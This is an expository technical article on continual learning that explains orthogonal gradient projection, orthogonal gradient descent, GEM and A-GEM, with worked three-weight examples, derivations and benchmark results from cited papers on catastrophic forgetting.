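# Orthogonal gradient projection for protecting learned subspaces during further training

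## What further training overwrites and how a projection prevents it

Orthogonal gradient projection is a technique for training a neural network further while keeping chosen parts of its behaviour fixed. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and some of those changes alter what the network learned earlier. The technique defines a protected subspace, a set of directions in which the weights may not move, and subtracts from every update the part that lies inside it. The rest of the update still reduces the error on the new data.

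Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, trace the idea to 1960, when Widrow and Hoff proposed a single-layer network called Adaline. Its training rule corrected the error on each new example with as small a change to the weights as possible. Even a small change can go in a harmful direction, so projection methods also record which directions are harmful.

### Weights, tasks and forgetting

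A neural network is a stack of layers. Layer $\ell$ takes a vector $h_{\ell-1}$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_\ell$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry:

$$h_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}).$$

The numbers in $h_\ell$ are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. Training also needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the outputs get further from their targets. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent takes a step downhill,

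$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, hence the name stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The loss covers only the data at hand. This does no harm if training shuffles all the data together, but in continual learning the data comes as a sequence of tasks, each a block of training data that the network learns after the previous block has become unavailable. Once task 2 begins, the loss no longer includes task 1, so two steps that help task 2 equally lower the loss equally, even if one of them ruins accuracy on task 1. The result is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses earlier abilities as it trains on something new. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* attributes this to the distributed way in which networks store what they learn, with the same weights serving many different inputs.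 Stability means keeping what was learned, and plasticity means remaining able to learn. Protection gives up some plasticity for stability.

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) trained a small network in sequence on five versions of MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. After training on the fifth version with plain SGD, the network's accuracy on the first had fallen to 60.6 percent. Training with full access to the earlier data gave 93.2 percent, so the network had the capacity to learn all five.

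Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a narrower set of texts, which creates the same situation on a larger scale. The original training data is often secret or too big to revisit. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Forgetting in Language Models* that fine-tuning can damage reasoning, robustness and safety behaviour as well as accuracy on particular tasks.

### Measuring what was lost

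Let $R_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished task $i$, with $T$ tasks in all. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined the two measures that most later work reports, average accuracy and backward transfer:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

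Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the network trains on later ones. If accuracy on task 1 was 90 percent when the network finished it and is 70 percent after task 2, BWT is −20 points. Negative BWT means forgetting, but BWT is sometimes positive because training on later tasks can improve accuracy on earlier ones.

Neither average accuracy nor BWT is much use alone. A method can have a BWT of zero, for example, because it learned little in the first place. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran a sequence of 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. One network trained through the sequence in the ordinary way, with five passes over each task, ended with an average accuracy of 0.43 and a BWT of −0.40. Twenty separate small networks, one per task, had a BWT of zero because no later task could overwrite them. Their average accuracy was only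 0.67, compared with 0.89 for one network trained on all the data shuffled together.

Definitions of BWT also vary, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that averages over every stage of the sequence, not just the end.

### Subspaces, projections and the null space

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. It contains everything that scaling and adding a few given vectors can produce:

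$$S = \{\,c_1 v_1 + \dots + c_k v_k\,\}.$$

Choose the $v_i$ perpendicular to one another and of length one, and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. Orthogonal projection, as the term is used here, removes from a vector $g$ its component inside the subspace:

$$g' = g - VV^\top g.$$

For a single direction $a$ of any length this becomes $g' = g - \frac{g\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a$.

The null space of a matrix $X$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Xv = 0$. Suppose that each row of $X$ is an old input and that the model is linear with weights $w$, so its outputs on those inputs are $Xw$. Adding any $v$ from the null space to $w$ leaves these outputs unchanged, because $X(w+v) = Xw$. Removing an update's component in the span of the old inputs puts the update in this null space.

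To find the relevant directions in a large matrix, most methods use singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as a ranked sum of simple pieces:

$$X = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the input space, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the matrix's content lies along it. Directions with $\sigma_i = 0$ belong to the null space. Activations from a real network are noisy and have some component along nearly every direction, so an exact null space may hardly exist. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore protect the smallest number of top directions whose squared singular values add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and leave the rest free for further training. Some old content lies along these free directions, so updates there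 can still change the protected behaviour. This change is called leakage.

### An example with three weights

Suppose a linear model has weights $w = (1,1,0)$ and output $w\cdot x$. It correctly outputs 2 for an old input $a = (1,1,0)$. A new input $b = (1,0,1)$ has target 3, but the model outputs 1.

With the loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot b - 3)^2$, the gradient is the error times the input:

$$g = (1-3)\,b = (-2,\,0,\,-2).$$

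A step of size $1/(b\cdot b) = 1/2$ removes the error on $b$ in one update, and the weights become $(2,1,1)$. No smaller change to the weights would fit $b$. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses this one-sample update. The output on $b$ is now 3, but the output on $a$ has also moved to 3, which is wrong.

Now project first. The component of $g$ along $a$ is $\frac{-2}{2}(1,1,0) = (-1,-1,0)$, and subtracting it leaves

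$$g' = (-1,\,1,\,-2).$$

This vector is perpendicular to $a$, so a step of any size along it doesn't change the old output. Peng and Vidal give the step size that fits the new example exactly as $1/(b^\top P b)$, where $P$ is the projection matrix. Here $Pb = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1)$ and $b^\top P b = \tfrac32$, so the step size is $2/3$.

| | Weights | Output on $a$ (should be 2) | Output on $b$ (should be 3) |
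|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $(1, 1, 0)$ | 2 | 1 |
| Plain step | $(2, 1, 1)$ | 3 | 3 |
| Projected step | $(5/3,\ 1/3,\ 4/3)$ | 2 | 3 |

The projected step changes the weights by a vector of length about 1.63, compared with 1.41 for the plain step. The projected step gets longer as the new input comes closer to the direction of the old one.

The plain step did damage because the two inputs overlap. It changes the old output by an amount proportional to $a\cdot b$, which would be zero if the inputs were orthogonal. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, proved a similar bound for a network in which only the last layer keeps training, with overlap measured between activations. Overlap does not always cause forgetting, since two identical tasks overlap completely but require the same outputs. In experiments on image classifiers, Ramasesh and colleagues found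 that forgetting was worst at intermediate task similarity, and Evron and colleagues found the same for linear regression when the model is trained once on each of two tasks.

The guarantee covers only $a$ and its multiples. On the nearby input $(1,1,0.1)$, the projected step moves the output from 2 to about 2.13. And if the new data gave a different target for $a$ itself, the model could not learn it, because the projected gradient would be zero. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) describes the general case. When no single set of weights solves both tasks, a learner of this kind stays at a solution to the old one, which is a poor outcome if the old answer was wrong or is now out of date.

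### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Replay puts old examples, or imitations of them, back into training, so that the loss rises when the old behaviour degrades. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered to the old task. Projection leaves the loss function unchanged and restricts the training steps, blocking certain combined movements of the weights and allowing the others without penalty.

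Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC with the loss

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\bigl(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $w^{\text{old}}$ holds the weights after the old one, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ estimates how sharply the old loss rises when weight $i$ moves. The sum treats every weight separately. In the three-weight model, raising the first weight and lowering the second by the same amount leaves the old output at 2. EWC charges for both moves, while projection permits them.

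Replay is probably the stronger rival to projection for language models. A language model can generate text resembling its old training data, which answers the usual objection that the data is gone. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on code in a hardware description language. They had the original model generate sample text from only a start-of-text marker, and penalised changes in the fine-tuned model's predictions on those samples. This eliminated almost all forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The result weakens the case for projection, though replay presumably gives little protection to behaviour that rarely appears in the samples.

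### Four things to protect

The three-weight model has one output and no inner layers, so it doesn't show that the choice of what to keep fixed matters in a real network.

The most direct approach is to protect the network's outputs on old data. Farajtabar and colleagues compute the gradient of each output with respect to all the weights and keep new updates perpendicular to those gradients. In a nonlinear network, this protects the outputs only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move.

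A stricter goal is to preserve a layer's activations, which requires the change $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights to satisfy $\Delta W\, h = 0$ for every old input $h$ to that layer. If every layer meets this condition, the network's outputs on old data are also preserved. But a network can keep its old outputs while its inner activations change. Ramasesh and colleagues give an example in which the later layers change by arbitrarily large amounts without any forgetting. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) sorts projection methods in much the same way, into those orthogonal to old gradients and those orthogonal to old inputs or features.

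Other methods protect directions in the weights and need no old data. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies SVD to the current weight matrix and confines new learning to the directions with small singular values. This assumes that old knowledge sits mostly in the directions with large singular values. That is plausible, but the inputs a layer will receive can't be determined from its weight matrix alone, and an input that lies along a direction with a small singular value gets no protection.

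The narrowest target to protect is one concept, such as whether a request is harmful. A readout, often a single direction $r$ in a layer's activations $h$, extracts the concept as a number $r\cdot h$. Protecting the concept would mean keeping that number constant on every relevant input while letting everything else change. Keeping $r$ constant is not enough, because $h$ depends on all the earlier layers and can change when they do.

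### Capacity and location

The usefulness of this protection depends first on how quickly it uses up a network's capacity. In the three-weight model, protecting both $a$ and $b$ leaves one free direction, and protecting a third independent input would use that up too. Large networks have far more directions but also far more to protect, and they eventually saturate, meaning that too few free directions remain for new learning. Capacity also limits replay. Marek and colleagues trained a model of six million parameters on 100 billion tokens (word pieces), close to the most it could store. After that, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty was.

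The other question is whether anyone can find the subspace that holds a particular piece of learning, down to a single concept. In the image classifiers that Ramasesh and colleagues studied, forgetting came mainly from the layers nearest the output, and resetting those layers to their old values restored much of the lost accuracy. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports a more localized pattern in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the rows of the final weight matrix that score each possible next token, and specifically in the rows for tokens rare in the new data. Findings like these narrow the search to a layer or a set of rows, but protecting one concept requires a direction within them and evidence that the network uses it.

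## How orthogonal gradient descent keeps old outputs fixed

Farajtabar and colleagues introduced orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) in 2019. It extends the three-weight example to networks with many layers. In that linear model, the direction to avoid was the old input $a$, because $a$ is the gradient of the output $w\cdot a$ with respect to the weights. In a deep network, the output gradient for each old example depends on the weights as well as the input. OGD records these gradients after each task and keeps later updates perpendicular to them.

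### Output gradients and loss gradients

A classifier has one output per class, its logit. Write $f_j(x;w)$ for the logit of class $j$ on input $x$, and $p_j$ for the probability that the network computes from the logits. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,\nabla f_j(x;w),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Once the network fits an example well, every coefficient in this sum is close to zero. If the network gives the right class a probability of 99.9 percent, for instance, the coefficient on the true logit is −0.001. The loss gradient has almost vanished, but the output gradients $\nabla f_j$ can be as large as ever, and moving the weights along them would still change the prediction.

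A method that recorded loss gradients would therefore record the smallest gradients on the examples the network had learned best. Rescaling these gradients to unit length wouldn't fully solve the problem, because each one is a single combination of the logit gradients, and an update orthogonal to it could still change individual logits. This is why OGD stores output gradients.

### The algorithm

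1. Train on task 1 in the ordinary way until the weights settle at $w^*$.
2. Sample some of the training examples and compute an output gradient $u_i$ for each one at $w^*$.
3. Make these gradients perpendicular to one another by the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its components along the earlier ones:
$$v_i = u_i - \sum_{j<i}\frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{v_j\cdot v_j}\,v_j.$$
Put the results in a set $S$.
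4. On task 2, compute the loss gradient $g$ for each batch, subtract its component along every vector in $S$, and take the step:
$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{v\in S}\frac{g\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\tilde g.$$
5. After task 2, compute output gradients for its examples, orthogonalise them against everything already in $S$, add them, and go on to task 3.

Step 3 matters because old gradients usually overlap. Suppose the three-weight model's outputs on both $a=(1,1,0)$ and $b=(1,0,1)$ must now stay fixed, and the new gradient is $(1,0,0)$. Subtracting its components along $a$ and $b$ separately gives $(0,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which is not perpendicular to either vector because their overlap is subtracted twice. Gram-Schmidt replaces $b$ with $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$. Subtracting the components along $a$ and this new vector gives $(\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, which is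 perpendicular to both old inputs.

With ten classes, fully protecting one example requires storing ten gradients, one for each logit. Farajtabar and colleagues call this version OGD-ALL. OGD-AVE stores only the gradient of the average logit, and OGD-GTL stores only the gradient of the ground-truth logit, which is the logit for the true label. Both store one gradient per example instead of ten.

Farajtabar and colleagues compared the three variants on a pair of rotated-digit tasks with 200 stored gradients. After the second task, accuracy on the first was 82.9 percent with OGD-GTL, 79.9 with OGD-ALL and 75.5 with OGD-AVE. OGD-GTL's lead is a little surprising, since it leaves the wrong logits free to rise above the right one. It may have beaten OGD-ALL because it covers more images. If the budget counts gradients, 200 of them cover 200 images under OGD-GTL but only 20 under OGD-ALL. They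 used OGD-GTL in their main experiments.

### Why the projected step still lowers the new loss

Split the new gradient into the part that OGD keeps and the part that it removes, $g = \tilde g + r$. The removed part $r$ lies in the protected subspace and $\tilde g$ is perpendicular to that subspace, so $\tilde g\cdot r = 0$ and

$$g\cdot\tilde g = \tilde g\cdot\tilde g + r\cdot\tilde g = \|\tilde g\|^2.$$

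Expanding the new loss around the current weights then gives

$$L(w-\eta\tilde g) = L(w) - \eta\,\|\tilde g\|^2 + O(\eta^2).$$

For a small enough step, the loss falls whenever $\tilde g$ is not zero. To first order, the decrease is proportional to $\|\tilde g\|^2$, compared with $\|g\|^2$ for a plain gradient step with the same learning rate, so the projected step keeps a fraction $\|\tilde g\|^2/\|g\|^2$ of the progress. In the earlier example, $g=(-2,0,-2)$ and $\tilde g=(-1,1,-2)$, so this fraction is 6/8, or three quarters.

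As in the three-weight model, learning stops if the whole gradient lies in the protected subspace. The proof also doesn't show how far the new loss can eventually fall. For linear regression, Peng and colleagues showed that OGD converges to the best fit to the new task among all the weights that solve the old ones, so no method that keeps the old tasks solved can fit the new one better.

### Results on handwritten digits

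The main experiment used the five scrambled-pixel tasks (permuted MNIST) described earlier. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. Farajtabar and colleagues trained it for five passes over each task at a learning rate of 0.001, and stored 200 gradients per task. The table gives the accuracy on each task after training on all five, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
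|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all data | 93.2 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| OGD | 79.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| EWC | 64.5 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 87.9 | 93.0 |
| Plain SGD | 60.6 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 87.7 | 92.4 |

On task 1, OGD closes a bit more than half the gap between plain and joint training. It learns task 5 exactly as well as plain SGD, so the protection causes no visible loss of plasticity over a task sequence of this length. A-GEM, which stores old examples and alters only the updates that conflict with them, preserves task 1 better than OGD.

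The ranking of the methods changes with the benchmark. After training on five tasks with digits rotated by 0 to 40 degrees, OGD had 75.6 percent accuracy on the first task and A-GEM had 72.6. When each task consisted of two classes of digits, OGD had 98.6 percent on the first task and A-GEM had 92.9. This second test is easy because every task had its own output layer that later tasks couldn't overwrite, and even plain SGD had 88.2 percent. All the methods failed badly when the tasks were very different, for example with rotations of more than 90 degrees.

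OGD can also correct a mistake in a network without disturbing its other behaviour. Chilkuri and Eliasmith (2022), in *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, trained a small image network on digits with the labels for 2 and 3 swapped, which gave it 78 percent accuracy on a correctly labelled test set. They stored output gradients for a few hundred images of the other eight digits and then trained on correctly labelled 2s and 3s. Accuracy rose to 98 percent, matching a network trained from scratch on clean data. A simple penalty on moving the weights did not work. The method requires knowing in advance which behaviour is faulty. The test also used a network with only about 20,000 weights.

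### The cost of storing gradients

A stored gradient has one entry for every weight. The digit network has 89,610 weights, counting biases, so 200 gradients contain 17.9 million numbers, or about 72 megabytes at four bytes each. After five tasks the total is 358 megabytes, a thousand times the size of the network. For a model with a billion weights, 200 gradients would need 800 gigabytes per task.

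Farajtabar and colleagues set the storage size to 200 items for both methods when they compared OGD with A-GEM, but each OGD item contained 114 times as many numbers as one of A-GEM's 784-pixel images.

They present the absence of stored data as an advantage for privacy. I would discount this.

In a fully connected network, the gradient with respect to each first-layer unit's weights is a multiple of the input, so the first vector in $S$ contains a readable copy of the image it was computed from.

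Computation also grows, because Gram-Schmidt takes on the order of $M^2N$ operations for $M$ stored gradients and $N$ weights, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020). The same paper proposes PCA-OGD, which keeps only the top principal directions of each task's gradients. PCA-OGD gave no advantage on permuted MNIST, where the tasks have no common pattern to compress.

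*SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, 2023) fixes the amount of memory in advance. Its simplest version keeps one $N \times k$ matrix $Y$. For each new gradient $g$, it draws a random vector $\omega$ of length $k$ and adds $g\,\omega^\top$ to $Y$. The columns of $Y$ become random combinations of all the gradients so far, and their span approximates the protected subspace. SketchOGD tended to do better than other compressed forms of OGD that used the same amount of memory. But it can protect at most $k$ directions, however many tasks arrive, and $Y$ is still $k$ times the size of the network.

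### Stored gradients go out of date

OGD computes the output gradients for the old data at the old weights and keeps using them after the weights change. It cannot recompute them because the old data is no longer available. Farajtabar and colleagues therefore assume locality, meaning that the new solution is close enough to the old one for the output gradients to be nearly the same.

A model with two weights and output $w_1w_2$ shows what happens otherwise. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and its gradient is $(1,1)$, so OGD permits movement only along $(1,-1)$. After a move of $t$ in each weight, the output is

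$$(1+t)(1-t) = 1-t^2.$$

The output falls to 0.99 at $t=0.1$ and to 0.75 at $t=0.5$. At $t=0.5$ the true gradient is $(0.5,1.5)$, but OGD still removes the component of each update along $(1,1)$.

In general, let $\Delta$ be the total movement since the old task and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Then

$$f(x;w^*+\Delta) \approx f(x;w^*) + \nabla f(x;w^*)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta.$$

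Every step is perpendicular to the stored gradients, so their sum $\Delta$ is too, and the middle term is zero for stored examples. The last term remains and grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. It depends on where the weights end up, not on the size of each step, so a small learning rate helps only if it leaves the weights closer to where they started. Large rates tend to overshoot and carry the weights further away. Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD sometimes performed worse than A-GEM at large rates, and they chose a rate low enough that reducing it further did not improve results.

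There is also leakage through old examples whose gradients OGD never stored. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, gives bounds that cover this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest first-order change in old outputs, averaged over the old data as a root mean square, that a unit move in any permitted direction can cause. For moves of length up to $\rho$, the worst-case rise in the old loss is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\rho^2 + O(\rho^3),$$

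where $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss curves as the outputs change. Under a further assumption about curvature, some permitted direction raises the old loss by at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\rho^2$, up to the same order of error. Training need not go in that direction, so this is a floor on the worst case and not a forecast.

With 200 gradients stored for 60,000 training images, $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to be zero. Storing more gradients helps. On the pair of rotated-digit tasks, OGD-GTL kept 76.4 percent accuracy on the first task with 20 gradients, 82.9 percent with 200 and 87.1 percent with 2,000.

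### The neural tangent kernel regime

There is a setting in which the stored gradients never go out of date. Define the neural tangent kernel as the overlap between the output gradients of two inputs:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;w)\cdot\nabla f(x';w).$$

A small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$. In very wide networks with standard initialisation, training moves each weight so little that the kernel hardly changes. This is the neural tangent kernel regime, also known as the lazy regime. The network is then nearly linear in its weights:

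$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that in this regime OGD does not forget any training example whose gradient is in its memory, no matter how many tasks follow. As in the three-weight model, this is because the weights later move perpendicular to the stored gradient. Protecting every training example this way requires unlimited memory. They also proved an upper bound on the error for unseen test examples. The bound for plain SGD includes a term for forgetting that the bound for OGD does not.

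*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) notes that a real network, which has finite width, follows the kernel model in the first phase of training, but even slight regularisation eventually makes it deviate from that model. To measure how this deviation affects OGD, Bennani and colleagues built OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points and the number of weights per training example in a task.

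| Benchmark | Weights per example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 15 tasks | 2 | 9.71 | 5.98 |
| Rotated MNIST, 15 tasks | 2 | 17.77 | 8.57 |
| Split CIFAR-100 (photographs), 20 tasks | 28 | 20.86 | 21.59 |
| CUB200 (birds), 10 tasks | 1,166 | 12.99 | 12.89 |

Fresh gradients cut forgetting by between a third and a half on the digit tasks and made no real difference on the other two benchmarks. Bennani and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the larger number of weights per example on those two, which keeps the kernel steadier. That fits the theory, but OGD still lost 13 to 21 points on them. If the kernel was steady, something else caused the loss, probably limited memory. The gain on the digit tasks may also come partly from protecting a larger subspace, since the published algorithm adds the fresh gradients to the old ones.

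Average accuracy hides how uneven the forgetting is. Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025), in *ONG*, tested OGD and OGD+ on 15 permuted tasks. At the end, OGD averaged 82.7 percent accuracy across all the tasks but only 38.9 percent on the first, where OGD+ kept 74.7 percent.

Staying in the lazy regime would protect old outputs better, but it limits how much a network can change its internal features to suit new data. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studied sequential training without OGD and found that forgetting increased with feature learning once a network left the lazy regime.

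### Natural gradients and the order of operations

Yadav and colleagues wanted to speed up OGD with the natural gradient, $F^{-1}g$. The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to parameter changes in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse lengthens steps in directions where they respond weakly. Their method, orthogonal natural gradient descent (ONG), applies $F^{-1}$ to each new loss gradient and each stored output gradient, then removes the new gradient's components along the stored ones, as OGD does.

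ONG did much worse than OGD. Its average accuracy on the 15 permuted tasks was 32.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for OGD, and its accuracy on the first task fell to 5.4 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. On rotated digits, ONG averaged 69.1 percent and OGD 77.7 percent. ONG learned the latest task slightly better than OGD in both cases, so its lower averages came from failing to protect what it had learned on earlier tasks.

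Yadav and colleagues attribute the result to a tension between the Fisher matrix and ordinary projection, but the algebra suggests a more specific cause. An old output stays fixed to first order only if the step is perpendicular to $\nabla f$, whereas ONG makes it perpendicular to $F^{-1}\nabla f$. For example, if $\nabla f=(1,1)$ and the Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, ONG stores $(\tfrac14,1)$ and permits the step $(4,-1)$, which changes the old output by 3.

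The same problem arises with any optimiser that rescales a gradient after the projection, including Adam, which is standard for language models. Min and colleagues avoid it by projecting the optimiser's finished update. That restores the protection, but the descent proof no longer applies, because the update is no longer the projected gradient. A step can satisfy both conditions if the projection itself takes account of $F$. With the old output gradients as the columns of a matrix $G$, the direction

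$$v = F^{-1}g - F^{-1}G\,(G^\top F^{-1}G)^{-1}G^\top F^{-1}g$$

satisfies $G^\top v = 0$, and a small step along $-v$ lowers the new loss unless $v$ is zero.

In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) use a related constraint, $G^\top F_{\text{old}}\,v = 0$, where $F_{\text{old}}$ is the Fisher matrix for the old tasks, so that weights with a strong influence on old predictions count for more. Their method beat OGD on rotated digits and on tasks that split digits or photographs by class, but took 40 to 80 percent longer to run. It did worse than OGD on permuted MNIST.

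## How GEM and A-GEM block only conflicting updates

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, removes only the part of an update that would harm an earlier task, whereas OGD removes everything the update has in common with a stored gradient, even if that part would help the old task. GEM keeps a small set of old examples and uses them at every step to check whether the update would raise the loss on an earlier task. If it wouldn't, GEM leaves the update unchanged.

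### One constraint for each old task

GEM stores the last examples from each task $k$ in a memory $\mathcal{M}_k$. While the network trains on a new task, the loss on each memory must not exceed its value when the new task began. Ensuring that no single step raises the loss is enough to satisfy this, so GEM doesn't need a copy of the old network.

Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss on $\mathcal{M}_k$ at the current weights. A small step $-\eta z$ changes that loss by about $-\eta\, g_k\cdot z$, so the loss does not rise, to first order, if $g_k\cdot z \ge 0$. When the new gradient $g$ fails this test for some old task, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that passes for all of them:

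$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\|z-g\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_k\cdot z\ge 0 \ \text{ for every old task } k.$$

This is a quadratic program with one unknown per weight, which meant 1.1 million unknowns for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on photographs. Its dual form has only one unknown per old task. Make the $g_k$ the rows of a matrix $G$ and give each constraint a multiplier $v_k\ge 0$. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|z-g\|^2 - v^\top Gz$ with respect to $z$ to zero gives $z = g+G^\top v$. Substituting this back leaves

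$$\min_{v\ge 0}\ \tfrac12 v^\top GG^\top v + (Gg)^\top v, \qquad \tilde g = g + G^\top v^*.$$

The corrected update is therefore the new gradient plus just enough of the old gradients to satisfy the constraints.

On the 20 rotated-digit tasks described earlier, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.89 and a BWT of −0.02 after five passes over each task. This accuracy was about twice that of ordinary training. With a single pass, GEM reached 0.86 and a BWT of +0.05, so training on later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones. Its main drawback is that it computes a gradient for every old task at every step.

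### One constraint for all the old tasks together

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced GEM's separate constraints with one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the combined memory of all old tasks, computes its gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$, and requires only that $g_{\text{ref}}\cdot z\ge 0$.

The dual now has a single unknown, and its objective is a parabola:

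$$\tfrac12 v^2\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2 + v\,(g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}).$$

The lowest point is at $v=-(g\cdot g_{\text{ref}})/\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. If that is negative, the constraint $v\ge 0$ makes the best choice $v=0$. The update is therefore

$$\tilde g = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}\ge 0,\\[4pt] g - \dfrac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}} & \text{if } g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}<0.\end{cases}$$

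The second line is the same projection as in the three-weight example, but A-GEM applies it only when the two gradients oppose each other.

### Half-spaces and lost dimensions

OGD requires $u\cdot z=0$ for each stored gradient $u$, and each independent equality permanently removes one dimension from the allowed updates. The inequality $g_{\text{ref}}\cdot z\ge 0$ excludes half of the space but still allows movement in every dimension, and old tasks can still improve. Even with many old tasks, GEM's permitted region keeps its full dimension as long as the old gradients are linearly independent. GEM and A-GEM also recompute the old gradients at the current weights, so the gradients don't go out of date as OGD's do.

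The drawback is that both methods need the old examples throughout training. The range of permitted updates can also become narrow. Chaudhry and colleagues found that as tasks accumulated, GEM had to correct the update at almost every step, while A-GEM's correction rate levelled off much lower.

The constraint is also weak at the start of a new task, when the gradient of the old loss may be zero. It then blocks no updates until the weights have moved and the old loss has risen.

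The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the helpful part of an update improves results. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared projecting only on conflict with always projecting while training a three-billion-parameter language model to shop on a simulated website. The model learned from both a reward for correct purchases and feedback from a teacher, so this was not a test of forgetting. Without projection, it succeeded on 55.8 percent of tasks. Protecting the reward gradient gave 59.4 percent when projecting only on conflict and 62.7 percent when always projecting. Protecting the teacher's gradient gave 58.4 and 38.9 percent, respectively.

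The collapse to 38.9 may have happened because the teacher's gradient had a weight of only 0.001, so always projecting removed far more from the reward gradient than the teacher's gradient put back. With a weight of 0.005, all four versions scored between 61 and 62 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

### How an average hides harm to one task

Suppose that two old tasks have gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0,3)$, and the new gradient is $g=(-1,1)$. Then $g\cdot g_1=-1$ and $g\cdot g_2=3$, so a step along $-g$ harms task 1 and helps task 2. The average of the old gradients is $(0.5,1.5)$, and

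$$g\cdot g_{\text{ref}} = -0.5+1.5 = 1.$$

This inner product is positive, so A-GEM leaves the update unchanged. GEM checks each task separately, and its dual solution $v=(1,0)$ gives $\tilde g=(-1,1)+(1,0)=(0,1)$. Requiring the update to be orthogonal to both task gradients would stop learning, because the two gradients span the plane. The table gives the first-order change in each loss for a step of size $\eta$.

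| Rule | Update $\tilde g$ | Old task 1 | Old task 2 | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | $(-1,1)$ | $+\eta$ | $-3\eta$ | $-2\eta$ |
| GEM | $(0,1)$ | 0 | $-3\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| Equality for both tasks | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

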